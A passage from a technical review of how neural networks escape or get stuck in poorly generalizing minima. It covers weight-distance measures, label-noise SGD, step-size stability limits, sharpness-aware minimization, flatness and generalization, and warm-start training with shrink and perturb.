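where $\rho_k$ is the norm of layer $k$ and every layer of $\tilde{W}$ has norm 1. Liao and colleagues removed the factors $\rho_k$, which affect the loss but not the accuracy, and computed the loss again. Across networks with different amounts of label swapping, the new training loss predicted the new test loss almost perfectly along a straight line, and it rose roughly in step with test error.

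So it may be possible to detect a bad minimum from the training data, by measuring the loss after removing the scale of the weights. But the evidence comes from small networks, and this normalization makes the outputs so small that all the losses lie very close to $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, the value for guessing. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot prove that a network with a lower normalized training loss will make fewer test errors.

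### How far the weights move

Liu and colleagues argue that vanilla SGD stays near the bad start while the full recipe travels far away from it. To compare an earlier set of weights $W_1$ with a later set $W_2$, they use the distance

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\|W_1 - W_2\|_F}{\|W_2\|_F}$$

They report these averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| From | To | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Vanilla SGD on true labels | 0.953 |
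| Random start | Adversarial start | 0.873 |
| Adversarial start | Vanilla SGD on true labels | 0.207 |
| Random start | Full recipe, trained from the random start | 3.917 |
| Random start | Full recipe, trained from the adversarial start | 3.902 |
| Adversarial start | Full recipe on true labels | 12.421 |

On these figures, the full recipe ends 60 times as far from the adversarial start as vanilla SGD does, mostly because the formula divides by the norm of the final weights, which weight decay makes small. Shrinking the weights to 1/13.4 of their original length without changing their direction would give a distance of 12.4. If training instead made the weights much longer, the distance would be close to 1 however far they had moved.

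The triangle inequality bounds how much the weights shrank. If $r = \|W_1\|/\|W_2\|$ is the ratio of the adversarial start's length to that of the final weights, then $d - 1 \le r \le d + 1$. A distance of 12.4 means the adversarial start was between 11.4 and 13.4 times as long as the final weights. Dividing the distance by the length of the start instead gives 0.93 to 1.09 for the full recipe and 0.17 to 0.26 for vanilla SGD. The full recipe still moves the weights further, by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 6, but that factor includes the shrinkage.

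The claim about vanilla SGD still holds after this correction. A distance of 0.207 limits the angle between the starting and final weights to about 12 degrees, so the solution is close to the start in both length and direction. For the full recipe, a distance of 12.4 is compatible with any angle, so it doesn't show how much the weights changed direction. We know that the full recipe finds a different function because test accuracy rises to 95%.

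Results for the other architectures are consistent with the idea that networks generalize poorly when they stay near the adversarial start. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, vanilla SGD moved DenseNet-40 by 0.35 to 0.54 and the other three architectures by only 0.16 to 0.26, and DenseNet-40 lost the least test accuracy. But the comparison covers only four architectures, and DenseNet-40 differs from the others in many ways.

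Liu and colleagues also infer from the distance of about 0.9 that bad models lie close to every random start. The formula makes this conclusion unreliable. Together, the last two rows of the table show that fitting random labels increased the length of the weights to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their length at the random start. The weights moved a distance of about two to four times that starting length.

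### Whether explicit regularization does the work

Liu and colleagues take their results as evidence that explicit regularization matters far more to the success of large networks than researchers had thought. They argue that besides selecting among models that fit the data equally well, regularization changes the path of training long before the network fits the data, by making complicated models look worse and simple ones easier to find.

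When training started from the adversarial initialization, adding either data augmentation or weight decay to vanilla SGD raised test accuracy by at least 27 points. The implicit bias of vanilla SGD was too weak to produce this improvement on its own with the training schedule used.

Momentum is the main evidence against the stronger claim that only explicit regularization can help SGD recover from a bad start. It leaves the loss unchanged, yet it removed the effect of the start better than either adding a penalty or altering the images did. When the gradient stays roughly constant, a momentum of 0.9 adds up past steps to $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$ times the size of a single step, so adding momentum without lowering the learning rate is similar to training with a learning rate ten times higher. These larger steps may be enough to move SGD away from the bad start.

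Two NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Liu and colleagues raised the learning rate as a possible explanation. One asked for experiments with a constant rate, and worried that a minimum found with small steps at the end of the first stage could easily be lost when the second stage began with large ones. The other suggested that a large learning rate alone might get the network out of the bad minimum, and noted that the full recipe plateaus for many epochs and can't fit the training data completely until the learning rate drops, while vanilla SGD fits it early. Once vanilla SGD has fitted every example with a small loss, the gradients are tiny and the weights almost stop moving. Under the full recipe, the weights keep moving at the high learning rate for much longer.

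Liu and colleagues write that an unusual learning rate schedule, or a very large rate for a few steps, could force vanilla SGD to leave a bad start, but they kept to standard schedules to isolate the other factors. This choice makes the comparison between rows of the table cleaner, but the experiment therefore cannot show whether explicit regularization is in general stronger than the implicit bias of SGD. The submitted title included the phrase "Explicit Regularization is Stronger than Implicit Bias". The meta-reviewer asked for "can be stronger" instead, and noted that regularization and the learning rate may trade off against each other in networks with batch normalization.

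That trade-off matters here because ResNet-18 uses batch normalization. Multiplying the weights that feed into a normalized layer by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged, since the layer rescales its signals anyway. The loss is therefore the same at $cw$ as at $w$, and it follows that

$$\nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c} \nabla L(w)$$

The gradient is $c$ times smaller and the weights are $c$ times longer, so at the same learning rate, the relative change in the weights per step is $1/c^2$ as large. If the growth by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 applied evenly across these layers, each step from the adversarial start would rotate the weights about 5 to 21 times less than at their original length. Both starts used the same nominal learning rate, but the effective rate was probably much lower for the adversarial one. Weight decay shrinks the weights and so raises the effective rate again. This may be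 part of how it helps SGD recover from the adversarial start, in addition to any preference it creates for simpler functions.

### Large starting weights without random labels

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the regularization separately, though they used a different kind of bad start. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only true labels, starting from random weights whose overall scale they varied from 0.1 to 2.5. For each training method, they measured the spread, the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales. A small spread means training has erased the effect of the scale.

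With vanilla SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128, ResNet-9 got more than 99.5% of the training images right at every scale of initial weights. But its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, close to the 84.8% and 56.0% that Liu and colleagues found for their two starting points. Liao and colleagues also found in 2018 that test performance worsened with larger initial weights. Long weight vectors may therefore account for much of the damage from random labels, although neither study tests this directly.

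The table shows what reduced the spread, in percentage points, for ResNet-9.

| Training method | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, $\ell_2$ penalty 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

A higher learning rate removed most of the effect without any explicit regularization. Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, also removed most of it in runs without weight decay. But explicit regularization has a large effect of its own. With the learning rate fixed at 0.01 and a batch size of 128, adding a strong $\ell_2$ penalty cut the spread from 23.8 points to 0.3. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 at the lowest learning rate changed almost nothing.

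Momentum behaved much like a higher learning rate. With batches of 16, it reduced the spread from 22.8 points to 10.9, close to the 9.7 points obtained with a tenfold higher learning rate. With batches of 128, neither change helped much. These results support the view that the effect of momentum in Liu and colleagues' table comes from step size. A standard recipe with momentum, weight decay, augmentation and a learning rate of 0.1 left no spread and reached 94.2% test accuracy, in line with their result for the full recipe.

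Das and colleagues explain these results with running totals over the $K$ steps of training. If $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, $b$ the batch size and $\lambda$ the strength of the $\ell_2$ penalty, the totals for SGD are

$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{k<K} \eta_k^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_{\ell_2} = \lambda \sum_{k<K} \eta_k$$

$T_{\text{SGD}}$ tracks the effect of taking finite, noisy steps, and $T_{\ell_2}$ tracks how much the penalty has shrunk the weights. $T_{\text{SGD}}$ depends on the square of the learning rate, so training at a low rate adds very little to it, even over thousands of epochs. With batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a $T_{\ell_2}$ of about 0.94 still left a spread of 17.4 points, while a value of about 4.7 reduced it to less than 1. Das and colleagues derive these totals from simpler models and present them as a way to organize their results,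 but do not prove that they apply to networks like these.

The CIFAR schedule of Liu and colleagues gives a $T_{\text{SGD}}$ of about 4.6 for vanilla SGD and a $T_{\ell_2}$ of about 3.1 for weight decay without momentum. The weight decay value lies between the two cases above, which fits the partial and unsteady recovery they saw with weight decay alone. The vanilla SGD value fits less well. Das and colleagues found a spread of 9.7 points at a $T_{\text{SGD}}$ of about 4.7, but in the Liu experiment vanilla SGD from the adversarial start was 28.8 points behind. Either a network recovers less easily from memorizing random labels than from starting with large weights, or the totals do not carry over from one experiment to the other. Running vanilla SGD from the adversarial start at several learning rates would help distinguish these explanations.

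## Whether gradient descent leaves a bad minimum once there

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the second stage began with a large loss on the true labels. Suppose instead that a network already fits the true labels but has poor test accuracy. Training it further using vanilla SGD with small steps barely changes its weights. Weight decay, noise in the inputs or labels, and larger steps can all change them more, but this does not always improve test accuracy.

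### Why plain SGD stays

With the squared loss $\ell_i = \frac{1}{2}(f_i(w) - y_i)^2$, the gradient for training example $i$ is

$$\nabla \ell_i(w) = (f_i(w) - y_i)\,\nabla f_i(w)$$

At zero loss, every error $f_i(w) - y_i$ is zero, so the gradient of each example's loss is also zero. SGD averages these gradients over a random batch. The average is zero whichever examples the batch contains, so the weights do not move.

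When a network fits its training data perfectly, the gradient of every example is zero, so SGD has no batch noise to move it away from the minimum. At a minimum where the network cannot fit every example, the gradients cancel over the whole training set but not within a batch, so SGD keeps moving. Other optimizers also get stuck at a perfect fit. Wu, Ma and E point out in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (2018) that all global minima of over-parameterized networks are fixed points of both SGD and Adam.

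Cross-entropy is a partial exception because its loss never reaches zero. The gradient with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. When the loss on an example is 0.0001, the true class has a probability of about 0.9999, and the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to only 0.0002. Training therefore continues, but extremely slowly, as in the long CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues.

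### A linear example

A linear model with two weights shows what can and cannot correct a bad fit. The model has weights $w = (w_1, t)$ and is trained with squared loss on a single example, $x = (1, 0)$ with $y = 1$. Its output on this example is $w_1$, so every $w = (1, t)$ fits perfectly. Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0)$ but training ends at $(1, -3)$. At the new input $(1, 1)$, the right answer is 1, but the model outputs $1 - 3 = -2$, which has the wrong sign.

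The gradient of the loss is $(w_1 - 1,\, 0)$. Its second component is zero everywhere, so gradient descent never changes $t$.

Weight decay does change it. A penalty of $\frac{0.01}{2}\|w\|^2$ adds $0.01w$ to the gradient, and with a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies $t$ by $1 - 0.1 \cdot 0.01 = 0.999$. The penalty also pulls $w_1$ down slightly, to $1/1.01 \approx 0.990$. The output at $(1, 1)$ becomes positive once $|t|$ falls below 0.990, which takes about 1,110 steps.

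Noise in the second input coordinate has almost the same effect. If each step trains on $x = (1, \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fresh random number with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + t\varepsilon - 1)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 t^2$$

The last term is an $\ell_2$ penalty on $t$ with strength $s^2$. For $s = 0.1$ the strength is 0.01, and $t$ shrinks on average by the same factor of 0.999 per step. Unlike weight decay, the noise does not pull $w_1$ away from 1. Data augmentation works in a similar way when it varies something that is constant in the training set.

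Label noise does not change $t$ here. With the label $1 + \varepsilon$, the gradient becomes $(w_1 - 1 - \varepsilon,\, 0)$, so only $w_1$ jitters. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is the same at every $w$, with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. All the minima are therefore equally sharp, and a preference for flat minima cannot favor $t = 0$ over $t = -3$. Large steps cannot either, because all of these minima are stable for step sizes below 2 and unstable above it.

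With cross-entropy (here the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-w_1})$), $t$ still never changes, but $w_1$ keeps growing. The sign at $(1, 1)$ becomes correct once $w_1$ exceeds 3, which takes about 190 steps of size 0.1 from $w_1 = 1$. But $w_1$ grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so the correction would take about 220,000 steps starting from $t = -10$ and nearly 5 billion from $t = -20$. This drift can therefore repair a bad fit, but rarely within a realistic training run.

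### Label noise in nonlinear models

Label noise matters when the minima differ in sharpness. The simplest case has one training example, with input 1 and label 1, and a model whose output is the product of two weights, $uv$. Every pair with $uv = 1$ fits this example perfectly. At these minima, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) equals $u^2 + v^2$, which is 2 at $u = v = 1$ and about 16 at $u = 4$, $v = 0.25$.

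Let $g = uv - 1 - \varepsilon$ be the error on a noisy label. A gradient step replaces $u$ with $u - \eta g v$ and $v$ with $v - \eta g u$, and a little algebra gives

$$u_{\text{new}}^2 - v_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 g^2)(u^2 - v^2)$$

Without label noise, $g = 0$ at every minimum, so the weights stop moving once they reach one. With label noise, $g$ is rarely zero, and each step shrinks the difference between $u^2$ and $v^2$ as long as $\eta|g|$ stays below 1. The weights move along the curve of perfect fits towards $u = v = 1$ or $u = v = -1$, where the trace is smallest. With a step size of 0.01 and label noise of $\pm 1$, halving the difference takes roughly 7,000 steps.

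Damian, Ma and Lee, in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, analyze the same effect in general networks. In their algorithm, each step adds fresh noise of $\pm\sigma$ to the labels of a batch of $B$ examples. Near a perfect fit, the noise shakes the weights most strongly in the directions where the loss is most curved, but the gradient also pulls them back most strongly there. For small steps the two effects cancel, and the weights spread out by the same amount in every curved direction, with variance $\lambda/2$, where

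$$\lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}$$

In a direction with curvature $h$, this spread raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2}h \cdot \frac{\lambda}{2}$ on average. Summed over all directions, the increase is $\frac{\lambda}{4}\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 L$. The increase is smaller where the valley is wider, so the average gradient step moves along the valley towards flatter minima. Label noise thus acts like an explicit penalty on the trace of the Hessian.

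For larger steps, the penalty on a Hessian eigenvalue $h$ becomes

$$\lambda\left(\frac{h}{4} + \frac{\eta h^2}{16} + \frac{\eta^2 h^3}{48} + \dots\right)$$

so it falls more heavily on large eigenvalues. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies $\lambda$ by 10.

Damian and colleagues prove that, from a start close to a perfect fit and under some smoothness conditions, label-noise SGD comes near a point where the gradient of the loss plus this penalty is close to zero. That point need not be the flattest minimum, and the theorem does not cover test accuracy. They informally connect the penalty to a known bound on generalization error, but lowering the penalty need not improve generalization. In the product model, every minimum $uv = 1$ computes the same function, so moving to a flatter one changes no predictions. In other models, moving to a flatter minimum does change predictions. Damian and colleagues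 cite an earlier proof by HaoChen and colleagues that, in a linear model whose coefficients are quadratic in the weights, label noise recovers a true solution with few nonzero coefficients.

A linear function represented by two layers of weights can also behave like a nonlinear model. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a very wide network of this kind that starts from large random weights. Label noise makes the second layer's weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the first layer's weights. The weights then move far from where they started and align with the true solution. Without noise, such a network can fit the data while its weights barely move.

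### Escaping from 48% test accuracy

To test their theory, Damian and colleagues started label-noise SGD from two ResNet-18 networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly. They trained the first for 2,000 epochs, using the full training set at every step, and it reached 76% test accuracy. The second was their network with 48% test accuracy, made with Liu and colleagues' two-stage recipe.

The loss had to be changed to have a minimum at finite weights, so both starting networks finished their training on true labels with label smoothing of 0.2, which moves some of the target probability from the true class to the others. With smoothing, the scores that minimize the loss are finite, and the loss equals the average loss under random label flips. The networks also used a variant of batch normalization that treats each image separately, so the gradient for one example did not depend on the rest of its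 batch.

From each start they ran SGD for 1,000 epochs with batches of 256, flipping each label with probability 0.2 and drawing new flips at every step. They used no augmentation or weight decay and tried several learning rates. Test accuracy reached that of ordinary SGD from random weights when training began from the 76% start, and came within 1% of it from the 48% start. Test accuracy rose as the estimated trace of the Hessian fell, and the effect was stronger at higher learning rates. Adding momentum improved the results, as expected from the tenfold increase in $\lambda$.

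This is the most direct evidence that SGD can leave a very bad minimum without augmentation or an added penalty. The network started with zero training error and nearly reached the full baseline by the end. But the baseline was SGD from random weights, so the comparison does not separate the effect of label noise from that of the learning rate. The second starting point came from training at a learning rate of 0.01, and a minimum that is stable at that rate may not be stable at a higher one. Damian and colleagues argue that ordinary SGD would stay at the minimum because its gradients vanish there. The gradients do vanish exactly at the minimum, but SGD could still be unstable close to it.

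Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods at the same learning rate, 0.1, but from ordinary starting weights. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, flipping 5% to 20% of the labels at each step raised test accuracy by about 1.5% over vanilla SGD. That is a modest gain over a network that was already good, and it is little evidence of how much of the recovery from 48% came from the noise.

### Minima too sharp for the step size

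A minimum can be a fixed point of gradient descent and still be unstable. Near a minimum with curvature $a$ along one direction, the gradient at distance $x$ is about $ax$, so a step changes the distance from $x$ to

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta a)x$$

The distance shrinks if $a$ is below $2/\eta$ and grows if $a$ is above it. In a network, the relevant curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum where this eigenvalue exceeds 20. If the eigenvalue is 25, each step multiplies the distance by $-1.5$, and in the quadratic approximation a displacement of one millionth grows to more than 1 in 35 steps. Even rounding error can therefore move the weights away from a point where the gradient is zero.

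In the product model, gradient descent can leave a sharp minimum for a flatter one without any noise. At the minimum $u = 4$, $v = 0.25$, the largest eigenvalue is about 16. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent is stable for eigenvalues up to 20, so it stays. With a step size of 0.2, the limit is only 10. If the output starts 0.01 above its target, the error first grows by a factor of about 2.2 per step, with alternating sign, and reaches about 5 after nine steps. The formula for the imbalance shows that errors this large quickly bring $u^2$ and $v^2$ together. The output then returns to its target at a minimum where the largest eigenvalue is about 2.

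SGD can also leave minima where full-batch gradient descent would stay, because a step size that is stable for the average loss can be too large for some examples. Wu, Ma and E illustrate this with a model with one weight and two training examples. At one minimum, the losses of the two examples have curvatures of 0.2 and 3.8. At the other, both have curvature 2. The average curvature is 2 at both minima, so full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.7 is stable at either. SGD with one example per step multiplies its mean squared distance from the minimum by 0.16 per step near the second minimum, but by about 1.75 near the first, so it leaves the first.

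They call the variation in curvature between examples the non-uniformity $s$, and show that a stable minimum for SGD must roughly satisfy

$$a \le \frac{2}{\eta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s \le \frac{\sqrt{B}}{\eta}$$

when the batch size $B$ is much smaller than the training set. A larger step tightens both limits, while a smaller batch tightens only the second. Wu, Zhang and Su (2022) later proved a related result for the squared loss: at any stable minimum of SGD, the square root of the sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues is at most of order $\sqrt{B}/\eta$.

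Wu, Ma and E measured the sharpness of minima found by full-batch gradient descent. They used the squared loss to train a fully connected network on 1,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. The table gives the largest eigenvalue, averaged over five runs.

| Step size | Limit $2/\eta$ | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
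|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

Almost all the minima lie just below the limit, although the theory only requires them to be somewhere below it. Later experiments by Cohen and colleagues (2021) suggest why. According to the summary in *Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest eigenvalue rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then stays near that value, while the loss keeps falling, though unevenly. Small steps therefore allow training to end at sharp minima, even when flatter ones exist.

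Cross-entropy again limits this argument. As the network assigns higher probability to the correct labels, both the loss and its curvature fall towards zero. In the linear example with logistic loss, the curvature is about 0.2 at $w_1 = 1$ but only about 0.00005 at $w_1 = 10$. So a bad minimum with a small enough cross-entropy loss can be stable at any ordinary step size. Wu, Ma and E used the squared loss for this reason.

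### Switching optimizers at a minimum

The stability limits predict when a change of optimizer will move a trained network out of its minimum. Wu, Ma and E tested this by training two networks using full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, then switching to other settings. One network fitted 1,000 FashionMNIST images, and the other fitted those plus 200 with random labels, which lowered its test accuracy. The largest eigenvalues were 19.7 and 19.9, just inside the limit of 20, and the non-uniformities were 45.2 and 51.7.

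| Optimizer after the switch | Limit on stable minima | Test accuracy, correct labels only | Test accuracy, with 200 random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting network) | | 80.04% | 71.44% |
| Full batch, step 0.3 | eigenvalue 6.7 | 80.26% | 72.69% |
| Full batch, step 0.5 | eigenvalue 4 | 80.39% | 72.52% |
| SGD, step 0.1, batch of 1 | non-uniformity 10 | 80.73% | |
| SGD, step 0.1, batch of 4 | non-uniformity 20 | 80.40% | 72.42% |
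| SGD, step 0.1, batch of 100 | non-uniformity 100 | | 70.90% |

The predictions held in every case. When the starting network exceeded the new limit, training accuracy dropped suddenly, the weights moved to a flatter region within a few steps, and the network then fitted the data again. With batches of 100, the weights stayed where they were. The speed of the escape also supports the stability explanation, because random noise alone would take exponentially long to carry the weights out of a basin.

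The gains were small, from 0.2 to 0.7 points for the network trained with only correct labels and from 1.0 to 1.3 points for the other. In a further test on the data with random labels, SGD with a step of 0.4 and batches of 4 raised test accuracy from 69.5% to 73.25%. It started from a network trained with L-BFGS, an optimizer that adjusts its steps to the curvature and can therefore settle at much sharper minima. All these networks had come from ordinary training on their own datasets, and those trained on data with random labels had to keep fitting those labels after the switch. The experiments show that SGD leaves minima for the predicted reasons, but they don't show that leaving would repair a network as bad as the 48% one.

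An earlier comparison by Wu and colleagues (2017) also suggests that batch noise has a limited effect. They trained three convolutional networks on 10,000 MNIST images, with the full batch and with batches of 128. Small batches gave higher average test accuracy for all three, but the largest difference was 1.5 points, between 96.89% and 98.41%. Even the full-batch networks generalized well, so the noise in SGD cannot be the main reason the networks avoided bad minima.

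### Large steps and sharpness-aware training

*Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) trained small VGG networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at learning rates below and above the stability limit. Validation accuracy was roughly the same at all rates below the limit and sharply higher above it. Longer training at a high rate before switching to a low one led to flatter minima and better accuracy. On FashionMNIST, where the classes are nearly linearly separable, the improvement was much smaller.

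The learning rate can also be too large. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, found that only a certain range of initial learning rates led training to a region that contained good minima and no poor ones. Networks trained with rates below this range generalized poorly, and training with rates above it failed to find such a region.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) pursues flat minima more directly. Before each step it moves the weights a fixed distance $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

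$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\nabla L\left(w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}\right)$$

SAM avoids the vanishing gradients of plain SGD. However small the gradient at $w$ becomes, SAM uses the gradient at a distance $\rho$ from $w$, where the loss is higher, so the weights keep moving. SAM does not help in the linear example, because the gradient never has a component along $t$, so the uphill move doesn't have one either.

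In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with SGD and switched to SAM near the end. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, one to five epochs of SAM were enough to reach almost the same test error as using SAM from the beginning. The largest Hessian eigenvalue dropped just as quickly. They explain this by analyzing a simplified version of SAM, in which the weights first leave the SGD solution exponentially fast and then settle at a flatter minimum in the same valley.

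Staying in the same valley may be enough for a network that already generalizes well, as these did. It would help a network at a bad minimum only if the valley also contains a good one, and the experiments did not start from networks built to generalize poorly. A useful test would be to run SAM for a few epochs from the 48% start and compare it with SGD at the same learning rate.

### When a flatter minimum is not better

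Escaping sharp minima helps only if flatter minima generalize better, which is not always true. In the product model, sharpness can change without affecting any prediction. Dinh and colleagues proved in 2017 that the same is true of ReLU networks, because multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by that factor leaves the function unchanged.

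Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, construct problems in which a flat minimum generalizes badly while a sharp one generalizes as well as possible. The problems are convex and smooth, which makes them much simpler than neural networks, and a minimum counts as flat only if the training loss is exactly zero throughout a ball around it. They prove that a full-batch method that minimizes the highest loss in such a ball can converge to a flat minimum and still do worse on new data than ordinary gradient descent. SAM can also do worse, and may not reach a flat minimum. These worst-case results show that flatness alone doesn't guarantee good generalization, but not how often flat minima generalize badly in practice.

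Galli and colleagues ran into a different problem in real networks. They designed methods that take the largest steps at which full-batch gradient descent still converges, and trained several architectures on 5,000 images at a time. With the squared loss averaged over $K$ classes, the largest Hessian eigenvalue cannot fall below $2/K$, because the second derivative with respect to each bias in the last layer is always $2/K$. Some runs reached this value within 100 steps and got stuck, with accuracy no better than guessing. In at least one layer, over 95% of the units output approximately zero. When they kept the step size below $K$, training passed through slightly sharper regions and often reached a low loss and high test accuracy.

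The stuck networks were at saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. They did not fit the training data, so they are not bad global minima. But they show that sharpness should be compared only between networks with similar training loss. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports a similar case on CIFAR-10, where a learning rate of 0.1 gave low sharpness by the paper's measure but poor accuracy because training was unstable.

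Among networks that do fit the training data, explicit regularization can improve generalization without making the minimum flatter. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found in large-scale experiments that networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or SAM often ended at sharper minima than networks trained without them, and could also generalize better. The paper suggests that sharpness partly reflects the function a network has learned. On synthetic problems, a tighter decision boundary raised the sharpness even when the network classified every new point correctly. So when weight decay or augmentation helps a network generalize despite a bad start, lower sharpness need not be the reason.

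Fan and colleagues nevertheless found that, for a given training set, flat minima generalize better than most sharp ones. Some sharp minima generalized better than the flattest, but gradient descent was unlikely to find them. The researchers could reach such solutions by adding training data, which removed the flattest of the old minima and made some of the better ones relatively large.

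## Poor solutions reached in ordinary training

Most of the poor minima described so far came from training on wrong or random labels, but training on true labels alone can also lead to a poor minimum. Starting from weights trained on part of the data lowers test accuracy by a few points, and starting from very large weights can lower it far more. Some small transformers begin to generalize only tens of thousands of steps after they fit their training data, a pattern known as grokking.

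### Warm starts

When new data arrive, developers can retrain a model from random weights or continue from its current weights, which is called a warm start. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, measured how much a warm start lowers test accuracy. They split a training set at random into two halves, trained a network on the first half until it converged, and then trained it on both halves. For comparison, they trained another network on both halves from random weights. They used true labels, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, with no data augmentation. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on held-out images, in percent.

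| Dataset | Optimizer | Random start | Warm start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 56.2 | 51.7 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | SGD | 18.2 | 15.5 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adam | 41.4 | 35.0 | 6.4 |
| SVHN | SGD | 89.4 | 87.5 | 1.9 |
| SVHN | Adam | 93.6 | 93.5 | 0.1 |

Training accuracy does not reveal the problem. When Ash and Adams plotted CIFAR-10 runs with 350 epochs per stage, the warm-started network and the fresh one both reached the highest possible training accuracy. A three-layer fully connected network lost up to 7.3 points from a warm start, while logistic regression, a linear classifier with a convex loss, lost less than one. Training for only a few epochs on the first half of the data was enough to hurt generalization.

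The choice of optimizer made a larger difference than the warm start. On CIFAR-10, the fresh network reached 56.2% with SGD and 78.0% with Adam on the same data. A learning rate of 0.001 is very low for SGD, and Das and colleagues found that the starting weights strongly affect the result at such rates. A poor choice of ordinary settings can therefore lower accuracy nearly as much as starting from random labels.

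Ash and Adams then tried to close the gap by testing every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates across the stages. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had apparently lost what they learned in the first stage. An $\ell_2$ penalty in both stages helped both kinds of network, so a gap remained.

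### Shrink and perturb

Their remedy, shrink and perturb, changes every weight once before each new round of training:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}} + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and no noise, this is a plain warm start. With $\lambda = 0$, it is a random start. Ash and Adams tested the method by giving a ResNet 1,000 more CIFAR-10 images at a time. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and a little noise, the network was as accurate as one retrained from scratch each time, and it trained much faster. Some smaller values of $\lambda$ gave higher accuracy than retraining and still took less time.

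Ash and Adams attribute the result to differences in gradient size. After the first stage, the network already fits the old images, so their gradients are tiny, while those of the new images are large. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases or batch normalization, multiplying all the weights by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 multiplies every score by $\lambda^L$. The predictions stay the same, but the network becomes less confident, so the old images produce substantial gradients again.

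For example, suppose a three-layer network with two classes gives the correct class a score 10 higher than the other. Shrinking the weights with $\lambda = 0.6$ multiplies this difference by $0.6^3 = 0.216$, leaving 2.16. The probability of the wrong class rises from about 0.00005 to 0.10, and the gradient with respect to the scores becomes about 2,300 times larger. Adding noise without shrinking also raises the gradients, but it damages what the network has learned, and it increased training time considerably without fully closing the gap.

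Shrinking also makes each later step larger relative to the weights. In layers followed by batch normalization, $\lambda = 0.6$ raises the effective learning rate by a factor of $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ for SGD and about 1.7 for Adam. If this is an important part of the remedy, a higher learning rate should work too.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained convolutional networks for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, then for another 70 on all of them. The networks reached the same final test accuracy whatever the size of the first portion when the researchers held the norm of each layer's weights constant and raised the learning rate again for the second stage. Raising the rate worked less well when they let the norms grow. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural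 Networks* (2025) also reports that a cyclic learning rate almost fully avoids the damage.

### Loss of plasticity

Researchers now often treat the warm-start gap as a form of plasticity loss, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning from later data. The network may fail to fit the new data, or it may fit them but generalize poorly. *FIRE* (2026) lists several possible signs of plasticity loss, including units that have stopped responding and weights that have grown very large.

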